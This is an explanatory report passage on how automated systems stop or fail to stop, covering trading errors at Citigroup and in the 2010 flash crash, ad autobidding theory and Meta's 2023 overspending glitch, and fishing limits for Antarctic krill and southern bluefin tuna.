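The cause of the recovery is uncertain. CME Group attributed it to the five-second pause. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed began to label the late reports as delayed. Prices recovered immediately afterwards, so traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The pause may still have been necessary.

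Most of these accounts are compatible. The program was probably a large part of the cause, but only because the market was already short of buyers. If its instructions had included a minimum price, it would have stopped selling during the fall, regardless of who else was to blame.

### Citigroup types the wrong number

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The two UK regulators that fined the bank, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each described what followed in a *Final Notice* (2024).

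The trader did check the size of the order. The box that should have displayed its value used an outside price feed, which was down that morning, so the software had substituted a price of −1. The box therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks, which a trader could override, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The "hard" blocks, which could not be overridden, cancelled the largest individual orders. A last window showed the true total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

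| Stage | Orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $25 billion |

The trading algorithm then began carrying out the order as instructed. Like many trading algorithms, it divided the order into small pieces to trade over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, though this was still 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

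This program also had a limited goal, but the limit was more than 7,000 times too high. Stopping at a target doesn't protect against setting the wrong target, so something outside the system has to check whether the target is sensible.

Citigroup's outside limits mostly did that job, but the FCA found that the bank lacked a hard block on the order as a whole. The existing hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with a maximum of $2 billion apiece. Citigroup's New York desk had had a block on whole orders since 2013. By the time of the error it was set at $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the entire order before any of it reached the market.

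Another limit was out of date. The trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the start of the COVID pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The system suspended eight orders under the 15% limit, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more under the 5% limit.

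People responded no faster than they had at Knight. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk spent part of the time phoning other desks and reading news services to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

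The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each software system separately. The bank never sent a trial order through all the systems in sequence, a test that could have exposed gaps between the controls. The two regulators fined the bank about £61.6 million in total.

### The limits that regulators require

In the United States, the main rule for brokers is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Brokers must have controls that block an order if it would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

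The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

Circuit breakers apply to the market instead of the firm. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the ones that the SEC approved a month after the flash crash. They halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. US exchanges later replaced these halts with price bands that move with the market, and nobody can trade a stock outside its band.

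Neither kind of limit can replace the other. A capital threshold would probably not have stopped the 2010 sale, which was deliberate and, according to CME Group, protected a $75 billion portfolio. A circuit breaker doesn't measure how much one firm has bought, so it would not stop a faulty router that trades steadily in a busy stock and builds up a ruinous position without moving the price by 10% in five minutes.

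European Union rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. In the UK, the PRA's rulebook requires trading systems to have appropriate thresholds and limits and to prevent erroneous orders. A kill switch is useful only after someone has worked out which program is at fault. Knight's staff had not worked this out when they removed the wrong code, and at Citigroup the trader took 11 minutes to notice the error and another three to cancel the order. An automatic limit would have acted within seconds in both cases.

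Staff can also defeat a limit by accident. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which meant buying and selling the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million, its maximum for a single order. Citigroup's staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, and split it into two orders small enough to pass. The first, for 2 million shares at any price, went through without a matching sale and pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit applied to each order separately, as in the example of the agent that empties a warehouse with five orders.

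The newest trading programs use AI, and they have still made the older kind of mistake. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that one AI trading bot sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip, and that users are responsible for such errors. Like the Citigroup order, this was a wrong amount, whereas the unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues found in the code of AI agents are closer to Knight's fault. A limit on the size of each payment would have prevented the $250,000 payment, but stopping an agent that made thousands of small payments would require a limit on the total.

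Some brokers expect worse failures. In *AI's Next Flash Crash?*, Dempster (2026), who is in charge of brokerage services and AI automation at the broker TradeStation, argued that brokers must update their controls before the market forces them to. She has a professional interest in the subject, but her argument is consistent with what happened at Knight and Citigroup, which both fixed their controls only after a large loss.

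### The failures and successes that nobody reports

Case reports don't show how often trading programs fail to stop, and smaller failures tend to become public only if a larger one follows. Knight's $7.5 million loss from test data appears in the SEC's findings on the firm's disaster the next year. The PRA described Citigroup's $2.7 million loss six years after it happened, in a notice mainly about the firm's much larger error in 2022.

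Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that firms such as Waddell & Reed may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades every year without problems. Aldrich and colleagues compared the day of the flash crash with 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar stress and the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed much the same path during the same hour of the afternoon but did not suddenly collapse.

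Public records contain little about limits that work. Knight's automatic shutdown for certain strategies appears in only one footnote of the SEC's order. Citigroup's hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of orders, but this became public only because other orders got through. If the London desk had used the same block as New York, the trader would have seen the whole order cancelled and typed it in again, and no regulator would have had a reason to write about it.

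## Automated bidding for advertisements

Software that buys online advertising usually has no set number of clicks or sales to reach, unlike the trading programs at Knight, Waddell & Reed and Citigroup, which each had an order of a fixed size to fill. The advertising software is designed to get as many clicks or sales as possible, and it typically stops when it runs out of money.

Websites often auction advertising space at the moment someone runs a search or opens a page. Advertisers used to choose a bid for each search term, but *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes automated bidding as now standard. The advertiser sets a goal, such as conversions (sales, sign-ups or other actions), a budget and sometimes a target return. At each auction, a model predicts how likely the viewer is to buy, and bidding software uses the prediction to set a bid. The platform that sells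 the space usually runs this software, though other companies also offer it.

### What the bidder maximises

The standard statement of the problem comes from three Google researchers, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*. Suppose that ad *j* is worth *v<sub>j</sub>* to the advertiser and costs *p<sub>j</sub>*, and that *x<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the bidder buys it and 0 if not. With a budget *B* and a target of *τ* dollars of value for each dollar spent, the bidder must

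maximise Σ *v<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

subject to Σ *p<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *B* and Σ *v<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *τ* Σ *p<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*.

The score counts only value, and cost appears only in the two limits, so any ad with some value raises the score, whatever its price. The objective is therefore unbounded, and the budget is a hard cap that ends the buying whether or not the advertiser has enough clicks or sales. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a later Google survey (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), explains that this suits advertisers who care more about clicks or sales than about cost. To maximise profit, they would have to put a money value on each sale, which can be difficult.

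Suppose four conversions are available, each worth $10, at prices of $2, $4, $8 and $16.

| Conversions bought | Price of the last one | Total spent | Total value | Value per dollar | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 | $10 | 5.00 | $8 |
| 2 | $4 | $6 | $20 | 3.33 | $14 |
| 3 | $8 | $14 | $30 | 2.14 | $16 |
| 4 | $16 | $30 | $40 | 1.33 | $10 |

With a $30 budget and no target, the bidder buys all four, though the last costs $6 more than it is worth. A bidder that maximised profit would stop at three.

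A target of 2 also stops the bidder at three conversions, because a fourth would lower the value per dollar to 1.33. A target of 1.3 lets it buy the fourth, even though that conversion returns only 62.5 cents per dollar. An advertiser who asks for $1.30 back on each dollar might not expect this, but the target applies only to the average, and the first two conversions are cheap enough to make up for the fourth.

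A target for return on ad spend acts as a spending limit that rises with every conversion the bidder buys. At a target of 1.3, each conversion worth $10 lets the bidder spend another $7.69. Getting some conversions at a low price can therefore lead the bidder to overpay for others. With a target of 1.5, the bidder stops after three conversions. If the first two became free, all four together would return $1.67 per dollar, so the bidder would pay $16 for the fourth, which is worth only $10.

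The budget does not rule out bad purchases either. If the advertiser doubled it to $60 and a fifth conversion became available for $30, a bidder with no target would buy that too, and the campaign as a whole would lose $10. Even the profit maximiser's score does not account for how many conversions the advertiser needs. The bidder would still buy a third order a day for a baker who can fill only two, unless someone lowered the value of a conversion after the second.

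### Why one factor is enough

A bidder whose only constraint is its budget should rank the ads by value per dollar and buy from the top until the money runs out. This sets a lowest acceptable ratio, *c*, so the bidder wants every ad that costs no more than *v*/*c*, where *v* is the ad's value. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bid of *v*/*c* wins only those ads. The bidder can therefore multiply every ad's value by the same factor, 1/*c*, and does not need a separate calculation for each ad.

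A target return does not change how the bidder ranks ads. Each ad adds *v* − *τp* to the margin by which the bidder beats its target. Ads that increase this margin are always worth buying. Ads that reduce it give *v*/(*τp* − *v*) of value for each dollar of margin used. This ratio is highest for the ads with the most value per dollar, so the bidder again buys in that order, down to a single cut-off.

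With both limits in place, the bid is

*b* = *v* × (1 + *α<sub>T</sub>*/*τ*) / (*α<sub>T</sub>* + *α<sub>B</sub>*)

where *α<sub>B</sub>* is the value that the bidder would gain from one more dollar of budget, and *α<sub>T</sub>* is the value it would gain if the target allowed one more dollar of spending. In the example with a $30 budget and no target, the last dollar buys 62.5 cents of value, so the formula gives a bid of $10/0.625, or $16, which is the price of the fourth conversion.

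Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that this formula is optimal only if the auction is truthful, meaning that bidders do best by bidding the most they would pay. Even then, because nobody can buy part of an ad, the result may fall short of the best possible by the value of two ads for each limit, and exceed each limit by about as much. These errors hardly matter to a campaign that buys thousands of ads. Google's ad exchange switched in 2019 to first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids and a single factor is generally not the best strategy.

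### Pacing

The bidder cannot work out the right factor beforehand, because it does not know which ads will come up or what its rivals will bid. It starts with a guess and corrects it, a process called pacing. Aggarwal and colleagues' survey describes a simple rule, from Balseiro and Gur, for a profit maximiser with a budget *B* to spread over *m* auctions. The bidder offers *v*/(1 + *α*), where *α* starts at zero. After each auction it replaces *α* with

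*α* + *η*(*p* − *B*/*m*)

or with zero if the result is negative. Here *p* is the amount it has just paid, and *η* is a small number that determines how fast it adjusts.

Suppose the budget is $100 for 1,000 auctions, or 10 cents per auction, and *η* is 0.03. If the bidder pays $1.10 in the first auction, *α* rises to 0.03 and its bid for a $10 conversion drops from $10 to $9.71. Each lost auction after that lowers *α* by 0.003, so ten in a row bring the bid back to $10. If the money runs out anyway, the bidder stops. Balseiro and Gur showed that when values and prices follow a stable pattern, the total shortfall against the best plan grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so the average shortfall per auction shrinks.

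Because *α* cannot fall below zero, this bidder never offers more than an ad is worth. A bidder that maximises value subject only to a budget has no such ceiling. If it is spending too slowly, pacing raises its bids, above the value of the ads if necessary, until spending is on schedule. In effect, pacing turns the advertiser's spending limit into a target.

### What a daily budget limits

On 1 June 2026, Google changed how it paces spending for campaigns that run only on certain days. Before the change, if a campaign had a daily budget of $100 and ran on 20 days of the month, Google aimed to spend $2,000. It now aims to spend $3,040, the most it will charge in a month on that budget. For a campaign that runs on 10 days with the same daily budget, the target rose from $1,000 to $2,000. The billing limits stayed the same, but advertisers who had counted on the old pacing had to lower their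 budgets. Keeping the 20-day campaign at $2,000 now takes a daily budget of about $66.

A daily budget does not strictly limit a day's spending either. Platforms treat it as an average so they can spend more on days with more potential customers.

| Platform | Most it will charge in a day | Most over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google, most campaigns | 2 times the daily budget | 30.4 times in a month |
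| Meta, newer rule | 1.75 times | 7 times in a week |
| OpenAI, for ads in ChatGPT | 2 times | 7 times in a week |

Google's figures come from its page *About spending limits*, and OpenAI's come from *Daily budgets*. Meta's limit used to be 1.25 times the daily budget, and Jon Loomer, who writes about Facebook advertising, quotes Meta's message telling advertisers about the higher limit. According to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*, advertisers cannot opt out of the extra spending or use the daily budget as a strict cap.

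Google promises to absorb any spending beyond its own limits. If an advertiser has a daily limit of $20 and receives clicks worth $23, Google bills $20 and absorbs the other $3. Google therefore has a reason to keep the cap working, which a company lacks when its customers pay for every failure.

### Meta's overspending in April 2023

In the early hours of Sunday 23 April 2023, Meta's advertising system used up the budgets of thousands of advertisers, mostly on Facebook, and many got almost nothing for the money. The trade publication AdExchanger initially reported estimates of tens of millions of dollars, and two weeks later said the total was probably hundreds of millions.

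Many of these advertisers had relied on a cost cap, a setting that limits what they pay for a conversion. If the cap is about $20 and few customers are available at that price, spending stays low even if the budget is high. Advertisers therefore set daily budgets at up to 10 or 20 times their expected spending, to avoid missing sales on an exceptional day. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch* reported that the cost caps had stopped working, and that Meta's sales staff partly blamed a tool for web-to-app advertising. The system then bought nearly worthless ads at very high prices.

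One advertiser, who usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday and had a daily budget of $50,000, had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a clothing maker who normally spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday and had a budget of $10,000. She lost $12,500, which was her budget plus the 25% overspend that Meta then allowed. In Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*, a Meta spokesperson said the company had no evidence of charges above that limit, although some advertisers reported paying more than double what they had agreed to.

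If Meta was right, the hard cap worked, but it took effect at more than 80 times the clothing maker's usual spending. A budget of $1,000 would have prevented nine-tenths of her loss. However, she had occasionally spent over $5,000 in a day when an influencer mentioned her clothes, and those days brought in sales. A fixed cap high enough to allow that spending would have prevented less of the loss.

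The reports disagree about whether the fault affected companies with cost caps. MediaPost wrote that it did not. Both accounts could be true of different advertisers, since AdExchanger linked the failure to accounts that used the web-to-app tool. Only Meta has the records that would settle the question, and it declined to explain the fault. The best outside figures come from the analytics firm Varos, which found that ad prices had at least doubled for about 36% of the 3,000 advertisers on its system, though these advertisers may not be typical of Meta's millions of customers.

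Agencies told AdExchanger that advertisers should expect refunds of half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as credit for more ads. Some refunds began on 12 May, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, but smaller advertisers complained that the process was slower for them. Meta rejected the clothing maker's first request for a refund.

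### Other failures of spending controls

Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’* describes an outage in which cost caps apparently failed again. Meta apologised but did not guarantee refunds, and one advertiser reported losing $6,000 and receiving a credit of about $80.

A failure in the summer of 2026 was closer to Knight's, because the software meant to stop the spending did not have current figures for it. The marketing software company NinjaCat offers a tool, Shape, that adjusts and pauses campaigns on Google when they approach their budgets. In late June, Google changed how its systems handle large data requests, and Shape began to receive spending figures late. NinjaCat's *Incident* warned that campaigns could exceed their budgets before the tool caught up, and that those already near the limit were at greatest risk. It is not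 clear how many did exceed them. Google's own monthly limit still applied, but customers using Shape to enforce a lower one had less protection.

Automated bidders can also fail by stopping. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads bug stalls spending for New Customer Acquisition* reports that from 15 May 2025, campaigns aimed only at new customers stopped spending their budgets. Advertisers lose sales when this happens, but no large bill alerts them to the problem. No regulator has published an account of any of these advertising failures comparable to the SEC's reconstruction of what happened at Knight.

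### When the bidders compete with one another

Automated bidders set prices for each other, so a bad purchase by one bidder can also prevent a good purchase by another. Suppose a bakery and a florist each have a target of 1, so neither may spend more in total than its ads are worth to it. One ad space is worth $100 to the bakery and nothing to the florist. A second is worth $1 to the bakery and $100 to the florist.

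Nobody competes for the first space, so in a second-price auction the bakery gets it for nothing and can afford to lose money on the second. If its bidder multiplies every value by 101, it bids $101 for the second space, beats the florist's bid of $100, and pays $100. The bakery has then spent $100 on ads worth $101, which meets its target. The florist cannot win without paying more than $100 and missing its own target. The two ads produce $101 of value in total, but would have produced $200 if the florist had won the second space.

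This is close to the worst possible outcome in a second-price auction. Researchers measure these outcomes by liquid welfare, which adds up the most that each advertiser could pay within its limits. For each advertiser, that amount is the smaller of its budget and its total value divided by its target. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that liquid welfare is at least half of the maximum possible when no bidder can gain by changing its factor.

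The guarantee depends on the auction and the bidders. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) cites a result that the guarantee falls to about 46% when some bidders maximise value and others maximise profit. In the generalised second-price auction, a common format for search advertising, there is no guarantee. The bidders may also never reach a stable state. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes work by Paes Leme and colleagues in which two simple bidders could reach either of two stable states, depending on where they started, and three could cycle forever. Other researchers have shown that certain pacing rules still secure half of the best liquid welfare in such cases.

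These are all worst-case guarantees, and real markets may do much better. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because they would need to know the value of every ad to every advertiser and all the budgets and targets. The platforms hold most of this information, and their models produce many of the value estimates.

High liquid welfare would not show that advertisers had stopped buying at the right point, either. If the advertiser in the earlier example has a $30 budget and a target of 1.3, it pays the platform another $16 for the fourth conversion. That purchase raises liquid welfare from about $23 to $30 but lowers the advertiser's profit from $16 to $10.

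## Fishing quotas as stopping rules

A fishing company can usually sell every extra tonne it catches, so, like an automated bidder, it tends to stop only when it reaches a limit someone else has set. In many large fisheries that limit is a quota, a hard cap on the season's catch.

The automated part of a fishery is usually the decision about how much boats may catch and when they must stop. Many authorities use a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that turns survey data into a quota. Some also add up the catches boats report and close the fishery when the total reaches a limit. Researchers have also trained AI systems to choose quotas, though mainly in simulation.

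A typical harvest control rule sets the quota according to the size of the stock. For example, a rule might let boats take 20% of the fish when the stock is at least 500 tonnes and none when it is 200 tonnes or less, with the percentage falling in a straight line in between. A stock of 1,000 tonnes then gives a quota of 200 tonnes. If the stock shrinks to 350 tonnes, the rate drops to 10% and the quota to 35 tonnes. A fixed quota of 200 tonnes would take more than half of the remaining fish.

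The formula gives the right quota only if the survey is accurate. If scientists estimate 500 tonnes of fish when there are really 350, the quota is 100 tonnes, nearly three times what the rule would allow for 350.

### Where the krill limit came from

Antarctic krill are shrimp-like animals about the size of a paper clip, and many whales, penguins and seals depend on them for food. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, made up of 26 countries and the European Union, manages the fishery. It decides by consensus, so one member can block any new measure.

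The commission uses a harvest control rule to set the catch limit for krill (CCAMLR, 2026). Scientists simulate the krill population over 20 years at different catch rates, drawing the starting stock and the supply of young krill at random from plausible ranges. They look for two rates. The first gives the spawning stock a 10% chance of dropping below 20% of its median unfished level at some point in the 20 years. The second leaves the median stock at 75% of the unfished level at the end of the period, which leaves food for the animals that eat krill. The scientists multiply the lower rate by the estimated stock to get the limit. In Area 48, which covers the seas around the Antarctic Peninsula and several island groups, they estimated the stock at 60.3 million tonnes from a survey in 2000, so the limit is 5.61 million tonnes a season, about 9.3% of the stock.

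The first test may not suit krill. In 2010 one of the commission's working groups noted that krill numbers vary so much from year to year that the chance of falling below 20% may be more than 10% even if nobody fishes. Applied strictly, the test would then allow no fishing.

In practice, the fleet stops at a much lower catch. When the commission first limited the krill catch in 1991, it worried that boats might take the whole amount from one small area. It therefore decided that if the catch passed 620,000 tonnes in a season, it would have to set separate limits for smaller areas. This figure is the sum of the largest recorded catches in each part of Area 48 and is unrelated to the number of krill in the water. Since 1991 the commission has changed the overall limit from 1.5 million tonnes to 4 million, then to 3.47 million and then to 5.61 million, but the 620,000-tonne "trigger level" has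 stayed the same.

The trigger was originally meant to prompt more detailed rules. Members could not agree on those rules, so the commission made the trigger a point at which fishing must stop. Since 2007, boats have been limited to 620,000 tonnes a season, and this cap applies until members agree on how to divide the larger limit.

### What happened when the local limits lapsed

In 2009 the commission also limited the catch in each of the four subareas of Area 48. Boats could take up to 25% of the trigger level near the Antarctic Peninsula, 45% around the South Orkney Islands, 45% around South Georgia and 15% around the South Sandwich Islands. The shares added up to 130% to give the fleet some choice about where to fish, but the total catch still could not exceed 620,000 tonnes.

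These local limits expired after the 2024 season. Members had been extending them a year at a time. One member blocked a further extension, according to a statement by the United States in CCAMLR's report of its 2025 meeting. The fleet could then take all 620,000 tonnes from anywhere in Area 48.

| Subarea | Limit until 2024 (tonnes) | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.1, Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
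| 48.2, South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| 48.3, South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| 48.4, South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 | None reported | None reported |
| All four | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

A season runs from 1 December to 30 November, so the 2025 season began in December 2024. Catch records in CCAMLR's report on the fishery are good evidence that the local limit had been working. Between 2013 and 2024, the total catch more than doubled, but the catch near the Peninsula stayed between about 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes every season. In the first season without the limit, the catch there rose by 118%, although the number of vessels stayed at 12.

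The monthly figures show that the extra krill came from near the Peninsula. In 2024 the fleet stopped fishing there in May, after slightly exceeding the area's limit, and spent the southern winter around South Georgia. In 2025 it passed the old limit in May but kept fishing there, catching about 256,000 tonnes from May to July, and almost no vessels went to South Georgia.

The lapse of the old limits allowed the increase near the Peninsula but may not explain all of it. The commission's Scientific Committee concluded, in CCAMLR's account of its 2025 meeting, that the increase could not have happened under those limits. It added that sea ice and the patchy, shifting distribution of krill may also have affected where the boats went.

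Voluntary restraint did little to replace the limits. At the 2025 meeting, some members recalled that the industry's association, ARK, had promised to spread the catch as the expired measure required, but that this had not happened. Chile reported that its industry had left the Peninsula once the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. But Chile took only about 3% of that season's krill, while Norway took 52% and China 37%. A company that leaves early also leaves more of the shared total to its competitors, so it may give up some of its catch without reducing the total catch.

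### Counting the catch in time

To close a fishery at the right moment, officials need a running total of the catch. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 23-06* (2022) requires krill boats to report their catch for each five-day period within two days of its end. Krill caught on the first day of a period may therefore not appear in the figures for about a week. In July 2025 the fleet was catching about 3,300 tonnes a day, so it could have caught some 23,000 tonnes in that week. According to CCAMLR's *Fishery monitoring*, officials use the reports to forecast the closing date. If they waited until the reports added up to 620,000 tonnes, they would close the fishery too late.

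The forecast was good. The fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months before the season was due to end, with a final catch of 624,918 tonnes. (The fishery report gives the year as 2026, which is a misprint.) The catch exceeded the trigger level by less than 1%, or about a day and a half of fishing at July's pace. Goodman (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure*, that the fleet had reached the trigger level for the first time.

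The delay of several days mattered little because the fleet took eight months to reach its limit. A count delayed by even a few minutes would have come far too late for Knight Capital's router. The local limits were harder to hit exactly because each was much smaller than the total. In 2024, the catch near the Peninsula went 6% over its limit.

### Whether the stop worked

The fishery reached the trigger level again on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the end of the season, according to *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026). People in the industry regarded this as a success. In Aker BioMarine's *The Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026), the chief executive of the company, which makes krill products, said the management was "working exactly as it should". The company pointed out that the trigger level is only about 11% of the full catch limit, and less than 1% of the 63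 million tonnes of krill estimated by a 2019 survey. It also reported that boats had fished across about 1,000 kilometres in 2026 and taken nearly 90% of their Peninsula catch after 1 April, outside the penguin breeding season.

The industry is right on the narrow point that the fleet stopped. It is also hard to argue that a catch of this size threatens krill as a species.

The critics are worried about where and when boats catch krill, which the total does not measure. ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026) argues that this matters just as much as the amount. Whales and penguins near the Peninsula feed on dense local swarms, so a boat that empties a feeding ground deprives them of food even if krill are plentiful a thousand kilometres away. An article in Maritime Review adds that reaching the limit year after year is a warning rather than a sign of success.

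The krill fishery still has a limit on the whole catch but has lost the limits on its parts. Citigroup had the opposite gap, with limits on the sale of each stock but none in London on the order as a whole. A single total also encourages the boats to race each other. The fleet caught krill faster in 2025 than in any earlier season, though good fishing conditions could also be partly responsible.

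The Scientific Committee sided with the critics in 2025 and advised that the trigger level alone was "not precautionary" because catches had become so concentrated. China disagreed, arguing that boats naturally gather where the krill are, that this had caused no ecological harm near the Peninsula the year before, and that every vessel had obeyed the rules. Russia wanted scientific criteria for measuring the effect of concentrated fishing before the commission acted on it.

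There is not enough evidence to settle whether the wildlife has suffered. The committee noted that measures of how tightly the fleet clusters do not directly measure its effect on the ecosystem. It also noted that the 2025 catch near the Peninsula was about half of 668,101 tonnes, a possible future limit for that subarea that many members considered to be based on the best available science. But Norway's plan for using that limit would have divided it among five smaller areas and between summer and winter, while the boats in 2025 could fish wherever they liked. China's argument that no harm occurred also can't be confirmed without the kind of monitoring that members agree is still missing.

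### Why nobody has replaced the limits

Most members want to spread the catch again, and so do the largest companies. Aker QRILL, which supplies Aker BioMarine with krill, supports smaller fishing areas and a large marine reserve. Its chief executive argued that the rules should set how the catch is spread, instead of leaving it to yearly changes in the krill and the fleet's behaviour.

The disagreement is about what else should change at the same time. At the 2025 meeting, Norway proposed taking the Peninsula out of the 620,000-tonne total and giving it the limit of 668,101 tonnes, with a combined limit of 500,769 tonnes for the other subareas. This would have raised the permitted catch to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025).

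The United Kingdom suggested a smaller change, with two options. The first would have kept the 620,000-tonne total and restored the local limits with new shares, including 248,000 tonnes for the Peninsula. The second would have let the Peninsula's limit rise to 395,000 tonnes over three years, possibly with more monitoring and some closed areas. Many members were willing to bring back the old limits unchanged, but some thought this would be a step backwards scientifically. Australia and others refused to raise the total without better monitoring and protected areas. The commission adopted none of the proposals.

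The 2026 talks in Hobart also closed without revised krill rules, on 30 October, as Heilprin (2026) reported in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*. The ten years in the headline refer to marine reserves, since the local krill limits had lapsed only two years earlier. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, described progress between Argentina and Chile on a reserve near the Peninsula. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) reported that key members agreed to hold an extra meeting to prepare new krill rules and the reserve for adoption in 2027. The season that opened on 1 December 2026 is therefore the third with a total limit but no local ones.

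The consensus rule has protected the total catch limit as well as preventing repairs. Members who wanted a much larger catch could not get one, because the 620,000-tonne limit has no expiry date and stays in force until everyone agrees to change it. The local limits did have an expiry date, so one objection to renewing them was enough to end them. When members disagree, a cap's survival can depend more on whether it has an expiry date than on how many of them support it.

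### A tuna quota that follows the stock

Southern bluefin tuna are large, slow-maturing fish that sell for high prices in Japan. By 2011, decades of heavy fishing had reduced the spawning stock to about 5% of its unfished level. That year the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna became the first international tuna commission to adopt a fully tested formula for setting its quota.

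The first version, the Bali Procedure, used two measurements. One was the catch rate of Japanese longline boats, which set lines carrying thousands of hooks. If the same effort brings in more fish, the stock has probably grown. The other was a count of young tuna made from aircraft over the Great Australian Bight. The procedure aimed for a 70% chance of rebuilding the spawning stock to 20% of its unfished level by 2035.

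The aerial survey later ended, and in 2019 the commission replaced the earlier procedure with the Cape Town Procedure, which still uses longline catch rates but adds two genetic methods. To estimate the number of two-year-olds, scientists take a small piece of tissue from live fish, release them and look for the same DNA in fish caught a year later. Suppose they sample 5,000 fish, later test 10,000 from the catch and find 20 matches. One in 500 of the tested fish had been in the first sample, so there were about 2.5 million two-year-olds (500 times 5,000). To estimate the number of adults, they look for parent-offspring and half-sibling pairs among the tuna they have tested, because two fish chosen at random are less likely to be related in a large population.

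In outline, the formula raises or lowers the current quota according to the longline catch rates and the adult estimate, then cuts the result if there are too few young fish. The commission normally uses the result for three years. The quota cannot change by more than 3,000 tonnes from one three-year period to the next, so a quota of 17,647 tonnes would rise only to 20,647 if the formula gave 22,000.

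This limit helps fishing companies plan, and it prevents one unusually good survey from causing a large increase. It also slows cuts. If the stock collapsed and the formula gave 12,000 tonnes, the quota would fall only to 14,647 tonnes and could stay there for three years.

The procedure therefore has an override clause. Each year the commission's scientists check for exceptional circumstances, such as survey results outside the range they tested or evidence of large unreported catches. If they find any, they judge how serious the problem is and can recommend a different quota. The clause guards against situations the designers did not foresee, but it also gives members a chance to argue for a quota they prefer.

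Before adopting either procedure, the scientists tested candidate formulas on many simulated tuna stocks. The stocks differed in features that nobody knows exactly, such as how many fish die of natural causes and how many young a small spawning stock can produce. In each simulation, the formula received imperfect data and set a quota, simulated boats caught the fish, and the process repeated for decades. For the Cape Town Procedure, the scientists adjusted the formula until the stock had a 50% chance of reaching 30% of its unfished level by 2035. They also tried harder cases, including a run of years with few young fish.

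The quota and the stock have both grown since then.

| Years | Quota (tonnes a year) | Stock compared with unfished level |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9,449 | About 5% in the 2011 assessment |
| 2012 | 10,449 | |
| 2013 | 10,949 | |
| 2014 | 12,449 | 9% in the 2014 assessment |
| 2015–2017 | 14,647 | 13% in the 2017 assessment |
| 2018–2020 | 17,647 | 20% in the 2020 assessment |
| 2021–2023 | 17,647 | 23% in the 2023 assessment |
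| 2024–2026 | 20,647 | |

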